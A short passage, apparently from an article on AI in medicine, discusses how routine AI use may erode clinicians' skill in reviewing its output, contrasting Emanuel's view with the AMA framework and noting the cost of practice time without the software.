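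The colonoscopy study described earlier suggests that routine use of AI can also erode the skill clinicians need to review its output. Emanuel and colleagues treat this loss of skill as a reason to expect the advantage of AI alone to grow. The AMA instead concludes in its framework that education must preserve physicians' independent expertise so that they can supervise AI.

Removing physicians from a task would not prevent the loss of skill, since they would get no practice at all. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Physicians Practice recommends setting aside time for clinicians to practise diagnosis without the software, and this time adds to the cost of review.
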